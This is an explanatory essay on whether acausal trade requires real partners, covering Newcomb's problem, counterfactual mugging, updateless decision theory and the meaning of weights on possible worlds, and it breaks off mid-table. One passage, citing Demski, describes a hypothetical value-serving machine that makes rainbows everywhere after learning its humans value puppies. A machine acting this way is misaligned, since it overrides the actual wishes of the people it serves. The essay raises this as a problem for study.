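# Whether acausal trade requires that its partners actually exist

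## What is acausal trade, and in what ways can a partner fail to exist?

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who can neither contact nor affect each other. Each does something the other wants because it can work out that the other is doing the same. The idea is part of decision theory, the study of how agents should choose under uncertainty. One of its roots is superrationality, Douglas Hofstadter's suggestion in the 1980s that people who reason alike can cooperate without communicating. Writers on the subject usually assume a very large universe or a multiverse, in which the partners are real but too far away for any signal to reach. Some decision theorists think the partner need not exist at all. Their opponents think an agent cannot trade with a partner it knows does not exist.

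### A trade between two regions

Suppose two agents live in regions of the universe so far apart that nothing sent from one region will ever reach the other. The first agent cares only about there being as many paperclips as possible, anywhere. The second feels the same way about staples. Left to itself, each makes 100 of its own good. But each region also holds some material that suits the other agent's product. By giving up 10 paperclips, the paperclip agent can make 50 staples, and by giving up 10 staples, the staple agent can make 50 paperclips. If both do so, the universe ends up with 140 paperclips and 140 staples. If only the paperclip agent does so, there are 90 paperclips and 150 staples.

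This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, yet both do worse when neither cooperates than when both do. Ordinary traders get around the problem with contracts or the prospect of doing business again. The two agents here can use neither, because neither agent will ever find out whether the other delivered.

The paperclip agent must instead have grounds for thinking that somewhere there is an agent who wants staples and can make paperclips with few resources. It need not know which agent, or where. The harder requirement is a link between their choices. The paperclip agent must have reason to think that if it makes staples, the other agent will make paperclips, and that otherwise the other agent won't. The staple agent must have reason to think that its own choice is linked to the paperclip agent's in the same way. The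 link can come from similarity, as when both run the same decision procedure, or from modelling, as when each simulates the other or proves something about how it will choose. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) reserves the name "acausal trade" for agents who simulate each other and calls the version that rests on similarity "evidential cooperation in large worlds". Others call both "acausal trade", and whether the partner must exist can be asked about either.

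None of this requires kindness. The paperclip agent places no value on staples and makes them only to get more paperclips. If it learned that the staple agent would make the 50 paperclips regardless, it would stop making staples, while an altruist would continue. It does have to care about paperclips it will never see, because an agent that wanted paperclips only in its own region would gain nothing from the trade.

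A trade also differs from a lucky guess. If the paperclip agent makes staples on a whim, and the staple agent happens to make some paperclips for its own reasons, both benefit. But neither act depended on the other, and the paperclip agent would have had its 50 extra paperclips without making any staples. In a trade, each side helps the other because it believes the other's help depends on its own.

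### Three ways to choose

The word "depend" raises a problem, because nothing the paperclip agent does can affect the far region. Why, then, should it keep its side of the trade? Philosophers have argued for decades over a similar puzzle, Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the opaque box or take both. A reliable predictor has already predicted the agent's choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

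Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an act by its effects. The boxes are already full or empty when the agent chooses. If p is the probability that the million is there, the opaque box alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and both boxes are worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. So the agent takes both. By the same reasoning, the paperclip agent makes no staples, because making them would leave it with 10 fewer paperclips and wouldn't cause any to be made. Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) points out that others would also be foolish to cooperate with such an agent, because it will never return the favour. Causal theorists know that people who take one box walk away richer. Their usual reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records, is that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They can even grant that it would be rational to train oneself beforehand to take one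 box, while denying that taking one box is itself rational.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges an act by how good the outcome is likely to be given that it performs the act, whether or not the act causes the outcome. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent who takes one box can expect $990,000 on average, and one who takes both can expect $11,000, so the evidential agent takes one. In the two regions, let c be the probability that the staple agent cooperates given that the paperclip agent does, and d the probability that it cooperates given that the paperclip agent does not. Making staples is the better choice when 50 × (c − d) is more than 10, so a fairly weak link is enough, provided c exceeds d by more than 0.2. But the link must still hold given what the agent already knows about itself. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that an agent who knows its own beliefs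 and desires learns nothing further about the prediction from its choice, so even an evidential agent would take both boxes. Critics answer that many agents lack such self-knowledge. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, still finds no consensus between the causal and evidential camps.

In updateless decision theory, an agent chooses a policy, a rule that fixes what it does in every situation it might face. It picks the policy that is best according to its prior, the weights it gives to possible worlds before taking any observation into account, and follows that policy even after learning which situation it is in. In Newcomb's problem it takes one box, since a reliable predictor leaves the million for agents with that policy. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) first described the theory. Dai's agent has preferences about how a list of possible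 worlds, each written as a computer program, should run. It never responds to an observation by setting the probability of some worlds to zero and rescaling the rest. It may ignore a world that its choice cannot influence, but that world stays on the list.

A second, related idea concerns what an agent controls. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein describe two identical programs playing a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A causal agent holds the other program's move fixed and defects. An updateless agent reasons that one algorithm determines both moves, so it can only score 2 or 1, and it cooperates purely out of self-interest.

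The agent has to pick its policy as a whole, because answers picked one at a time may not fit together. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes someone who tosses a coin, shows it to an agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing unless the agent's choice matches the one it would have made had the coin landed the other way. An agent that works out each answer separately may choose $10 if it expects to choose $10 in the other case, while an agent that compares whole policies chooses $20 both times.

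The evidential and updateless agents have behaved alike so far, but they differ once there is something to learn. In another example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down if he steals from her. Suppose, for illustration, that Alice loses 10 from a theft and another 40 from a hunt, and that Bob always steals from people who let thefts go but only one time in twenty from people who hunt him down. With a policy of hunting, Alice loses 50 one time in twenty, or 2.5 on average. With a policy of letting go, she loses 10 for certain. Hunting is therefore better ex ante, meaning judged by the prior. But if Bob steals anyway, the hunt only adds 40 to her losses ex post, meaning judged after learning which world is actual. An updating agent, one who first conditions on its evidence and then picks the best act, therefore lets Bob go, while an updateless agent hunts him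 down. Causal and evidential agents are both updating agents in the usual versions of those theories.

### Four kinds of absent partner

"Absent" can mean several things, and much of the argument about acausal trade depends on which of them a writer has in mind.

| The partner | Probability of the partner for an updating agent | Weight of the partner's world in the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Real but beyond reach | Close to 1 | Above 0 |
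| Of uncertain existence | Between 0 and 1 | Above 0 |
| Possible, but the agent knows it does not exist | 0 | Above 0 |
| Logically impossible | 0, once the agent knows the proof | Above 0 only if the prior leaves the proof out |

In the ordinary case, partners are distant but real. Treutlein assumes that the universe is probably large or infinite and holds vast numbers of civilisations, some similar enough to ours that human choices are evidence about theirs. In his model, each player knows its own type (its values and circumstances) and has beliefs about the types of all the others. When there are very many players, a player benefits from a compromise if the other types contribute at least as much as its own type gives up, with each type weighted by how common the player believes it to be. The whole type's sacrifice counts because a player who compromises can expect others like it to compromise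 too.

In the paperclip example, each staple agent who joins adds 50 paperclips to the total, and each paperclip agent who joins subtracts 10. By that rule, paperclip agents gain as long as they expect at least one staple agent for every five of themselves. Likewise, staple agents gain as long as they expect at least one paperclip agent for every five of themselves. If everyone agrees about the numbers, the trade works whenever paperclip agents make up between one sixth and five sixths of all the agents.

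Acausal trade needs little modification to allow for a partner that may not exist. Suppose there is at most one staple agent, it exists with probability q, and if it exists its choice is sure to match the paperclip agent's. Making staples then gives up 10 paperclips for an expected return of 50 × q, so it is worthwhile when q is above 0.2, provided that a staple agent, if there is one, would be about as confident that the paperclip agent exists. If the far region is empty, the paperclip agent has lost a bet, like a homeowner who insures a house that never burns down.

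Doubt about a partner reduces the gains from trade. Treutlein finds that when returns to resources follow a square root, the gains fall roughly with the square of each side's belief in the other. This is because a less likely partner is worth less, and each side also offers that partner less. The gains fall more slowly with logarithmic returns, but in both cases they reach zero when the belief does.

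All of these calculations use posterior beliefs, the ones an agent holds after taking its evidence into account. An updating agent can do them all if it accepts that its own choice is evidence about a choice elsewhere, which evidential theorists accept and causal theorists do not. So someone can reject updateless reasoning and still trade with distant agents, or with agents who may or may not exist. A strict causal theorist rejects trade with all four kinds of partner, so their objection is not specific to partners who do not exist.

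The calculation changes when the agent knows that its partner doesn't exist. Suppose that a coin toss long ago settled which of the two agents would ever come into being, and the paperclip agent, finding itself alive, knows that the staple agent never existed and never will. It assigns zero probability to a staple agent, so by the calculation above it would give up 10 paperclips and get none in return. Before the toss, however, the trade is better by the paperclip agent's own standard. With even odds, a policy on which whichever agent exists makes some of the other's good yields 70 paperclips on average (half of 90 plus half of 50), against 50 if each agent makes only its own. The best-known test of such reasoning is counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment about whether to pay up on a coin toss that one has already lost. All this assumes that the other outcome of the toss isn't real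 somewhere. If modal realists are right that every possible world is as real as ours, the staple agent does exist, in another world.

A partner is logically impossible if its existence depends on a false mathematical claim instead of a coin flip. Suppose the staple agent would have existed if the trillionth digit of pi were odd, but the digit is even. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit is in a state of logical uncertainty, meaning it is uncertain about something provable, and as far as it knows the partner might exist. After the calculation, the agent knows that no consistent world contains the partner. It is hard even to state what would have happened if the partner had existed. Soares and Fallenstein note that people seem able to reason sensibly about what would follow from a mathematical falsehood, such as how the internet's encryption would fail if certain hard problems were easy,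 but that in formal logic a falsehood implies everything. They knew of no formal method for evaluating such suppositions that a decision theory could use.

Impossible partners therefore need their own defence, and a person may well accept merely possible partners without accepting impossible ones. Stastny (2023) takes roughly this position in *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*. He allows that someone might care about what happens in a counterfactual world, but calls it nonsensical to care in the same way about an impossible one.

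The dispute is about partners whom the agent knows to be merely possible or impossible. Defenders of updateless trade hold that an agent should keep to the policy that was best according to its prior, even when that means giving something up to benefit someone it knows does not exist. Critics hold that only actual agents and actual outcomes can give anyone a reason to do this, so the agent no longer has a reason to trade once it learns that its partner does not exist.

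## How could an agent trade with someone who turned out not to exist?

The argument that an agent could trade with someone who turned out not to exist began with a puzzle in Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A being called Omega, which never lies and can predict what people will decide, asks a person for $100. Omega explains that it tossed a fair coin and got tails. If the coin had landed heads, it would have given the person $10,000, but only if they were someone who would pay the $100 on tails.

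Before the coin toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But the coin has now landed, and paying costs $100 and brings in nothing. Nesov asks whether giving up money for a purely counterfactual benefit can count as winning.

The puzzle rules out several reasons to pay. The person first hears of the game after the toss, too late to sign a contract that would punish a refusal. Omega will never return, so a reputation for paying wouldn't help. A twin in another branch of a quantum multiverse didn't collect the $10,000 either, because Nesov stipulates a coin that lands the same way in nearly all branches.

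One of Nesov's readers offered a more everyday version. A lottery van comes by while you are out, with two $100 tickets left, one of which will win $10,000. A friend buys one for you, and it loses. The reader asked whether you owe the friend $100. Another reader thought so, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when the friend bought it. But others pointed out that you also have reason to pay because you want to keep the friendship and want the friend to do the same again. Those reasons don't apply to Omega, so in the mugging the calculation made before the coin toss has to justify paying by itself.

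A few months later, a critic argued in the comments under Wei Dai's *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009) that the puzzle disappears once you specify when the program for the game is written. If you write it before the toss, it should pay, and if you write it after seeing tails, it should not. A defender of paying replied that you could have written the later program earlier, as a clause to run on tails, so anyone who decides after the toss is filling in half of a larger program. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether to judge the clause by the whole program or only by what happens on tails. Updateless decision theory judges it by the whole program.

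### Scoring a policy by the prior

Dai described the theory in August 2009, five months after Nesov's puzzle, in a post that did not yet use the name, as Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* records. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy f as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here E is one way all the possible worlds on the agent's list might run. M(f, E) is the probability that they would run that way if the agent's policy were f, and U(E) is how much the agent likes the result. The sum covers every E, and the agent follows the policy with the highest EU(f).

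Often what an agent wants in one world doesn't depend on what happens in another. In that case, as Dai noted in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent's preferences split into a weight for each world and a score for what happens inside it. The formula then becomes simpler:

EU(f) = Σ prior(w) × U(w, f)

Each world w contributes its prior weight times the value of what happens there under policy f. Dai applied this formula to the mugging, using an agent that starts with $100. If the agent pays, it ends with nothing in one world and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it has $100 in both. Paying is therefore worth $4,950 more on average, which matches Nesov's figure.

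Dai's original version scored one response at a time. In 2010, Dai corrected the formula to score whole policies, after finding that the best individual responses may not combine into the best policy, as in the coin game with $10 and $20. Diffractor's *UDT1.01* (2024) quotes this correction.

An updateless agent doesn't always pay Omega. Another of Nesov's readers invented No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If n is the prior probability of meeting No-mega and 1 − n that of meeting Omega, paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − n) and refusing is worth $10,000 × n, so the agent should pay only if n is below about one third. The updateless agent still gives No-mega its prior probability after meeting Omega, when an updating agent would disregard it.

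### One agent in each world

In the mugging, the person who sees tails pays so that the person who sees heads can collect. One can think of them as two agents with the same goals in different possible worlds. Nesov went further and gave them different goals.

In a post on indexical uncertainty, Dai asked why anyone's preferences about one possible world should depend on what happens in another if only one world is actual. Nesov answered that possible worlds can trade with each other. He gave the example of two agents who are equally likely to exist, though only one will. The coin toss between the paperclip agent and the staple agent was such a case. If each agent can do more for the other's goals than for its own, both can expect to achieve more of their own goals if each adopts a policy of serving the other's.

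The same reasoning works for uneven odds. Let world A, with prior p, contain only agent A, who wants paperclips, and let world B, with prior q, contain only agent B, who wants staples. Each can give up c of its own good to make g of the other's. If both do so, A loses c in world A and gains g in world B, so its expected gain is q × g − p × c. This is positive when g/c is greater than p/q. B's expected gain is p × g − q × c, which is positive when g/c is greater than q/p. With c = 1 and g = 3, the results are:

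| Prior of world A | Prior of world B | A's expected gain | B's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | +1 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | +0.2 | +1.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.6 | +2.6 |

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the odds are nine to one, so a three-to-one return is too low for A. B would gladly trade, but A won't. If these are the only two worlds, both agents gain from an even exchange when p is between 0.25 and 0.75.

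The agents don't have to exchange evenly, though. If costs and gains grow in proportion, B can offer to give up 9 staples for every paperclip that A gives up, and then each expects to gain 1.8. The agent that was less likely to exist has to give up more. But B has limited resources. If it can spare only 1 staple, A gives up a ninth of a paperclip in return, and each expects to gain 0.2, compared with 1 at even odds.

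An updating agent would not make this trade. Once A knows that its own world is actual, it gives world B a weight of 0, so its expected gain from trading is −1. B would have reached the same result if world B had been actual. Two updating agents therefore don't trade, even where each would have gained 1 ex ante. Armstrong describes both attitudes in *Acausal trade* (2017). Agents who settle terms before anyone exists can weight each other's interests by the probability of existing. If agents consider only those who actually exist, and the two cannot both exist, whichever one exists will have no qualms about ignoring the other.

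A also cannot rely on an earlier commitment. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, a causal agent would agree to pay Omega if it could commit itself before Omega takes the scan it bases its prediction on, and an evidential agent would agree at any time before it sees the coin. In the two-world trade, A has no such opportunity, because history forks before A exists.

Dai saw that if A can trade with B, then perhaps all sufficiently intelligent agents in all possible worlds should adopt a single compromise between their preferences. Someone replied in the thread that the agents can cooperate without changing their preferences.

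The formula for A's expected gain is correct only if A values paperclips in a world that has no A in it. Each agent also has to be able to work out the other's policy from the prior, and the two policies have to depend on each other, as in any acausal trade.

### Valuing a world one is not in

A person who wants money only for themselves has a stake in both outcomes of the mugging, because they are alive in both and can spend the $10,000. In the two-world trade they would gain nothing, because they don't exist in B's world and B can't make them rich. Philosophers call such values indexical, meaning that they refer to the agent's own place in the world. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai acknowledged that updateless decision theory assumes agents don't have indexical values. Humans seem to have them, and Dai didn't know what to do about that.

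Impartial aims suit this kind of trade better than self-interested ones. Someone who wants whales to survive can also prefer histories with whales to histories without them, even if that person was never born in any of those histories. To trade, however, they would have to keep giving those histories the same weight after learning that none of them happened.

In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Abram Demski calls values about what happens in other possible worlds "nosy neighbors". He argues that an agent can have such values without believing that the other worlds are real, because the actual world contains facts about what would have happened in them. An agent can care about those facts, such as the result someone would get by simulating another history in detail.

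But Demski's example also shows what such values can lead to. A machine is meant to serve human values, and its makers give even odds to humans valuing puppies or rainbows. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and a world full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If each possible set of values counts only what happens in its own world, the best policy is to find out what humans value and make that, which is worth 95 on average. If each set of values counts both worlds equally, finding out is still worth 95, but making rainbows everywhere is worth 100, because there is a one-half chance that humans value rainbows and the two worlds together are then worth 200. An updateless machine would therefore make rainbows even after learning that humans value puppies.

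Demski thinks human values may well be nosy, so doesn't want to give such values zero probability. Demski proposes treating the two sets of values as parties to a bargain, who fall back on an updating agent's policy if they can't agree. This is close to the condition that A and B must each gain before there is a deal. It protects the puppy-lovers from a policy that ignores them, but doesn't show that anyone should care about the other world.

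*Counterfactual trade* (2015), a LessWrong post, applies the idea to everyday morality. It suggests that treating others as you would like them to treat you is roughly what you would do if you were trading with their counterparts in a version of events where your positions were reversed. The trade works only if you care about your own counterpart and the other person's counterpart cares about the person in front of you. A commenter asked how anyone can trade with a figment of their own imagination. The author replied that the counterparts may be real people elsewhere in a large multiverse, or that pretending to trade with imaginary people may be a convenient rule that leaves real people better off. Both answers are sensible, but the people who benefit in them are real, so neither helps A, whose partner exists nowhere.

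### Working out what the absent agent would do

In the mugging, Omega does all the investigating, and the person only has to believe an honest account of the terms. In the trade, nobody tells A anything about B, so A has to work out that B could have existed, how likely that was, what B would have wanted, what B could have made and how B would have decided. B would have had to be able to do the same for A.

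In the formula, M covers all of this. Dai called it the agent's "mathematical intuition", and McAllister points out that Dai never said precisely how it works. Dai listed reasoning under this kind of uncertainty as an open problem and assumed, for the time being, that the agent has a subroutine for it. So updateless decision theory specifies what A should do with an estimate of B, but not how A could arrive at one.

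An agent can more easily work out what an absent partner would want if the two share a recent history. If a single coin toss decided whether A or B would exist, and A has good records of the time before it, A may know almost as much about B as B would have known about itself. Worlds that split off long ago are much less promising. A defender of the idea in the 2009 thread conceded that the information may be too sparse or scrambled to show what particular absent agents would want, and that most of them may average out to nothing specific. *Counterfactual trade* suggests looking for partners who are easy to think of from both sides, such as the person you would be dealing with if your positions were reversed.

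The two agents also need similar priors. If A thinks that B's world was too unlikely to consider, A won't trade, whatever B would have thought.

A can never check its estimate against B's behaviour, but in principle this does not matter, since agents in two distant regions can't check their estimates either. An agent in a distant region can, however, treat the civilisations it observes as a sample and draw conclusions about those it cannot see. A sample of actual civilisations is weaker evidence about one that never existed, since its differences from the actual ones may be why it never existed.

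### What links the two policies

Even if A has a good idea of B, A still needs to know whether B's policy would vary with its own. Let r be the probability that B would give if A's policy is to give, and s the probability that B would give if A's policy is not to give. A's expected gain from giving is then q × g × (r − s) − p × c. At even odds, with c = 1 and g = 3, this gain is positive only if r exceeds s by more than one third.

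In the mugging, the same calculation requires r to exceed s by only one percentage point, because the prize is a hundred times the payment. An Omega that predicted correctly 51% of the time, whatever the person's policy, would be accurate enough. More importantly, the person can explain why the prize is linked to their policy. Omega is present in both outcomes, and on heads it works out what the person would have done on tails and pays accordingly.

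The two-world trade has no such go-between, because nobody in world B has ever met A or anything that A left behind. A and B have to predict each other, each knowing that the other is doing the same. This works most simply if A and B run the same decision procedure and differ only in their goals. One computation then determines both policies, as it did for the two identical programs in Soares and Fallenstein's Prisoner's Dilemma, so r is close to 1 and s is close to 0.

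If B would have been an updating agent, it would have kept its staples whatever A's policy was, so A would give up a paperclip for nothing. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B would have matched A's policy, and that otherwise B's policy would not have depended on A's. Then A expects to gain 0.25 by giving. If A puts the chance of matching at 25%, it expects to lose 0.125.

Omega also delivers the reward. This is easiest to see in a symmetric version of the mugging, where Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if the person would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who would refuse either way ends up with nothing, and someone who would pay either way ends up $9,900 richer. That gain is certain, so it is hard to call paying irrational. In the two-world trade, by contrast, the one agent in the actual world gives up 1 unit of what it wants,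 whichever world that is, and nothing that happens there makes up for it. If that agent is A, its return consists entirely of paperclips in a world that isn't actual.

Even an updating agent might pay Omega if Omega predicts by running a detailed simulation, because the agent may wonder whether it is the simulation. *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that causal and evidential agents who take this possibility seriously can pay just as updateless ones do. The same could happen to A. If B would have predicted A by simulating it in full, A cannot rule out that it is the simulation, living inside B's world, where its payment might bring it real paperclips. But if that is why A pays, A is betting that B exists, so it is again trading with a partner whose existence is uncertain. To trade with a B that it knows to be absent, A has to be sure that it isn't in a simulation, for instance because B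 would have reasoned about it without simulating it in full.

### Are the traders physical things?

Nesov thinks the parties to an acausal trade are abstract computations, and the physical agents in the various worlds are only instances of them. Nesov therefore rejects the description used so far, in which A and B live in worlds and one of them is always missing. Computation A controls world A through its instance there. The two computations have to reason about each other, but their instances carry out the deal, each in its own world.

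Dai's 2009 post already tended toward this view. It treats a decision as choosing what a certain piece of code will output. The consequences of the choice include whatever then happens in every program that runs that code, or different code that always gives the same output. On this account, a computation doesn't have to be located in any particular world. B can work out what A's procedure would output even if nothing in B's world has ever run it, much as people can work out the result of a chess move that nobody has played.

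This makes the link between the policies easier to understand. A doesn't send anything to world B, but its decision answers a question that B could have asked, and the answer is the same wherever anyone asks it. The view also gives a straightforward sense in which both partners are available for a trade, since the result of a coin toss doesn't affect whether a computation exists.

Human beings may be too messy to be instances of any neat computation, but Nesov has suggested a version of the idea that requires less. Two physical agents rely on a simple shared procedure, built from whatever they both know about each other, even if that is very little. The procedure specifies what each should do, and each agent commits to following its own part. It acts as an adjudicator between them and can be far simpler than either agent. For example, it could be a rule that whoever exists will spend a tenth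 of its resources on the other's goals.

However, the adjudicator can only issue instructions, which an agent in world A has to carry out. That agent is physical, has a limited supply of material, and knows that no staple agent ever existed to follow the other half of the rule. Describing the traders as computations explains how its policy could be linked to that of a nonexistent agent. But it doesn't give the agent in world A a reason to care about the paperclips that the link would have brought, and without one it will keep its material for itself.

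## Does it matter whether the other worlds are real?

Someone could say that agent A does have a reason to make staples, because its partner exists in a possible world as real as A's own. A bolder reply is that an updateless agent can ignore whether other worlds are real. It multiplies the weight of each world by the value of what happens there and adds up the results, and the total is the same whether the weights stand for beliefs, degrees of existence or something else. If that is right, the agent doesn't need a multiverse. The arithmetic holds for many agents, though not all, but it doesn't explain why an agent should keep giving weight to a world that it has learned is not its own.

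### What the weights could mean

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai listed four readings of the weights, all of which Dai had considered or held at some point.

The usual view is that only one possible world is real, and a probability is a degree of belief about which one it is. Dai saw three difficulties with this view. It seems arbitrary that this world is real and not another. Most possible worlds are lifeless, so we would have to be very lucky to be alive. And we know nothing about the process that makes a world real, so we have no basis for choosing the probabilities.

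One could instead hold that all possible worlds are real, and that a probability is a belief about which of them one is in. Our being alive then takes no luck, since some worlds were bound to contain life and only those contain anyone to wonder about it. But before making any observations, a person has no reason to favour one world over another, and the probabilities can't all be equal if there are infinitely many worlds, because they must add up to one and equal probabilities would add up to zero or infinity.

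Another possibility is that some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is. "Reality fluid" is an informal name for this supposed quantity of existence. Dai objected that it seems arbitrary which worlds get more of it, and that before observing anything we again have no information about how much each world has.

Finally, all possible worlds may be real, and the weights may measure how much the agent cares about each, which is called the caring measure. This measure looks arbitrary too, but Dai thought that might matter less, since people are allowed to have arbitrary values. Dai also admitted that this view may only turn the choice of weights into another hard problem about values, which may never be solved.

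Two of these readings assume modal realism, the philosopher David Lewis's view that every possible world is as real as ours. On this view, "actual" works like "here", because people in each world use it to refer to their own. No world can affect any other. Lewis knew that other philosophers found the view hard to believe.

Dai leaned towards the caring measure because arbitrariness is least of a problem for it. A prior should describe someone who has observed nothing, so it should contain no information about the world, but any particular set of weights contains some. For instance, weights that depend on the length of the program that produces each world also depend on the choice of programming language. Saying that evolution gave us a sensible prior doesn't solve this, because if evolution works roughly like a learner that updates on evidence, it must have started from a prior with the same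 problem. The caring measure also fit Dai's view that ordinary updating is only an approximation to updateless decision theory.

The readings have different consequences for A, whose world came about because of a coin toss:

| Reading | Which worlds are real | What a weight measures | What A learns about world B from the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One real world | One | Belief about which world is real | World B isn't real |
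| Self-location | All | Belief about which world the agent is in | A isn't in world B |
| Reality fluid | All, but some more than others | How real a world is | A isn't in world B |
| Caring measure | All | How much the agent cares about a world | A isn't in world B |

If only one world is real, A learns that the staple agent never existed, and anyone who thinks A should still trade has to explain why. On the other readings, the staple agent still exists and A only learns its own location. A's position is then much like that of an agent trading with a distant region of the same universe. Even an updating agent could make such a trade, under the same conditions as with any distant partner. Since the partner exists on these readings, they don't show that an agent can trade with a partner who doesn't.

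### Branches of a quantum universe

The phrase "caring measure" comes from the philosophy of physics. According to the Everett or "many-worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of the universe. This makes it hard to explain what a 30% probability means, since every outcome is certain to happen in some branch.

Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch’s Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, answered that the number measures how much a rational person cares about that branch. A person about to make a measurement knows what will happen, but will have several successors and must weigh their interests against each other. Greaves gives the example of someone who can sign a form before an experiment. If they sign, their successor in one branch will have to eat olives, which they hate, and their successor in the other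 will get chocolate. If they don't sign, neither gets anything. Supposing the olives are as bad as the chocolate is good, they should sign only if they care more about the chocolate branch.

The same weights determine how a person bets. Someone who cares about a branch to degree 0.3 would pay up to 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar in that branch and nothing in the others.

Quantum theory gives each branch a weight, the square of its amplitude, and Greaves argues that rational people care about branches in proportion to their weights. They can't care about every branch equally, because there is no definite number of branches. The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace had tried to prove that rationality requires people to follow this rule. Greaves found one of their assumptions hard to justify and preferred to accept the rule as more or less basic.

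Philosophers still disagree about the proof. Saunders (2021), in *The Everett Interpretation*, defends it as showing why agents should care about branch weights rather than, say, the number of four-leaf clovers in each branch. Kent (2009), in *One world versus many*, regards the weight as just a number attached to a branch, and calls it "a very strange manoeuvre" even to postulate a caring measure.

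Greaves argues that choices matter even if everything happens somewhere, because people choose between whole gambles. All the branches of the chosen gamble will happen, but the gambles they turned down will not. Dai can argue similarly that if the agent's code outputs "give" in a certain situation, the same code doesn't output "keep" in that situation in any other world.

Still, Greaves's theory supports A less than the shared vocabulary suggests. Physics assigns a weight to each quantum branch but not to each possible world. And Greaves cares about people in other branches because they will all be real.

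Price (2008) develops this point further in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*. Price argues that we normally give less weight to unlikely outcomes because we care about actual things over merely possible ones, and the weights reflect how confident we are about which things are actual. Price imagines losing a leg to a shark and having surgeons attach a copy of the other leg, at a small risk of losing both. If the operation succeeds, nobody needs to feel sorry for the version of the patient who lost both legs, because that person doesn't exist. But if the surgeons instead copy the patient's whole body and take the leg from the copy, someone really does wake up with no legs. Price finds this much more troubling, and no less so if that person wakes up in a branch with a very low weight.

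Price was arguing against Greaves, but A faces the same difficulty. A can disregard world B if it isn't real, as the patient disregards the unlucky version of themselves. If world B is real, A has to explain why events there should matter less than events in A's own world.

### Caring about worlds that nobody runs

In Dai's and Greaves's accounts, the worlds the agent cares about are real. In 2014 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in decision theory, suggested that an agent can have preferences about worlds without those worlds having to exist. Garrabrant believed in a multiverse of all mathematical structures, an idea associated with the physicist Max Tegmark, but denied that any part of it exists more than any other. The post presented this view as an imaginary conversation and invited readers to show what was wrong with it.

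One speaker describes the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a simple rule. In the story, a large square of live cells eventually gives rise to a civilisation. One of its creatures has worked out how to build a device that would destroy everything, and others are trying to stop it. The listener hopes they succeed.

The speaker then keeps changing the story. First the project becomes secret, so the listener will never find out what happens. Then the researchers cancel the simulation. The listener still hopes the creatures survive, which now means hoping that the rules would lead to something good if anyone ran them for long enough. When the speaker says the rules are really very complicated and take millions of bits to describe, the listener still hopes so but cares much less, because the listener finds an interesting world more beautiful and more important when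 it comes from simple rules. Finally, the speaker suggests that nobody has ever run a simulation or ever will, and the listener would still prefer the simple rules to lead to life.

The speaker admits having similar preferences, but says they are negligible next to preferences about things that exist. The listener doesn't think "existence" in this sense refers to anything. Someone who cares about worlds in proportion to their simplicity will make the same decisions as someone who thinks simple worlds are more likely to exist. The speaker objects that such a person wouldn't actually expect to see a simple world. The listener replies that they prepare for seeing simple things because they care more about those cases, and asks how this differs from expecting to see them.

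The conversation makes a good case that someone can consistently have preferences about a world that nobody runs. But the listener never has to give anything up for the creatures, and says they will mostly act to improve our world because it is easier to change. A, by contrast, has to give up real paperclips. If it gives up one for every three that B would make, it has to care about a paperclip in B's world more than a third as much as one in its own. People who hope the creatures survive may not care about them nearly that much.

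### Why the readings usually agree

When A could give up 1 paperclip for 3 in world B, and the worlds had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, its expected gain was 0.2. That calculation treated the weights as the chances that each world is real. The arithmetic and the result are the same if A thinks both worlds are real and cares about them in the ratio of 7 to 3, or if it thinks seven tenths of the reality fluid is in its own world.

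An agent can combine the readings without changing its choices. Someone who thinks a world is twice as likely as you do, but cares half as much about what happens in it, will make the same choices as you. Choices depend only on the product of the weight and the value, so nobody could tell from an agent's choices alone how much of that product was belief and how much was care.

A programmer could build an updateless agent without deciding what its weights on possible worlds mean, and the agent would trade whether or not other worlds were real.

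But this comparison assumes that the weights stay fixed after the toss. An agent whose weights are beliefs about which world is real would ordinarily change them after seeing how the coin landed, while an agent whose weights measure how much it cares about each world would have no such reason to, because learning which world it is in needn't change what it values. So the readings agree on what an updateless agent does, but they give it different reasons for remaining updateless.

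### Where they part

The calculations agree only if the agent can score each world separately. Suppose that an agent's value is the square root of the total goods in all real worlds, so that each extra good adds less than the one before. There are two worlds with equal weights, and the agent can choose between two ways of distributing 16 goods:

| Goods in the two worlds | Value if both worlds are real | Expected value if only one is real |
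|---|---|---|
| 0 and 16 | √16 = 4 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2 |
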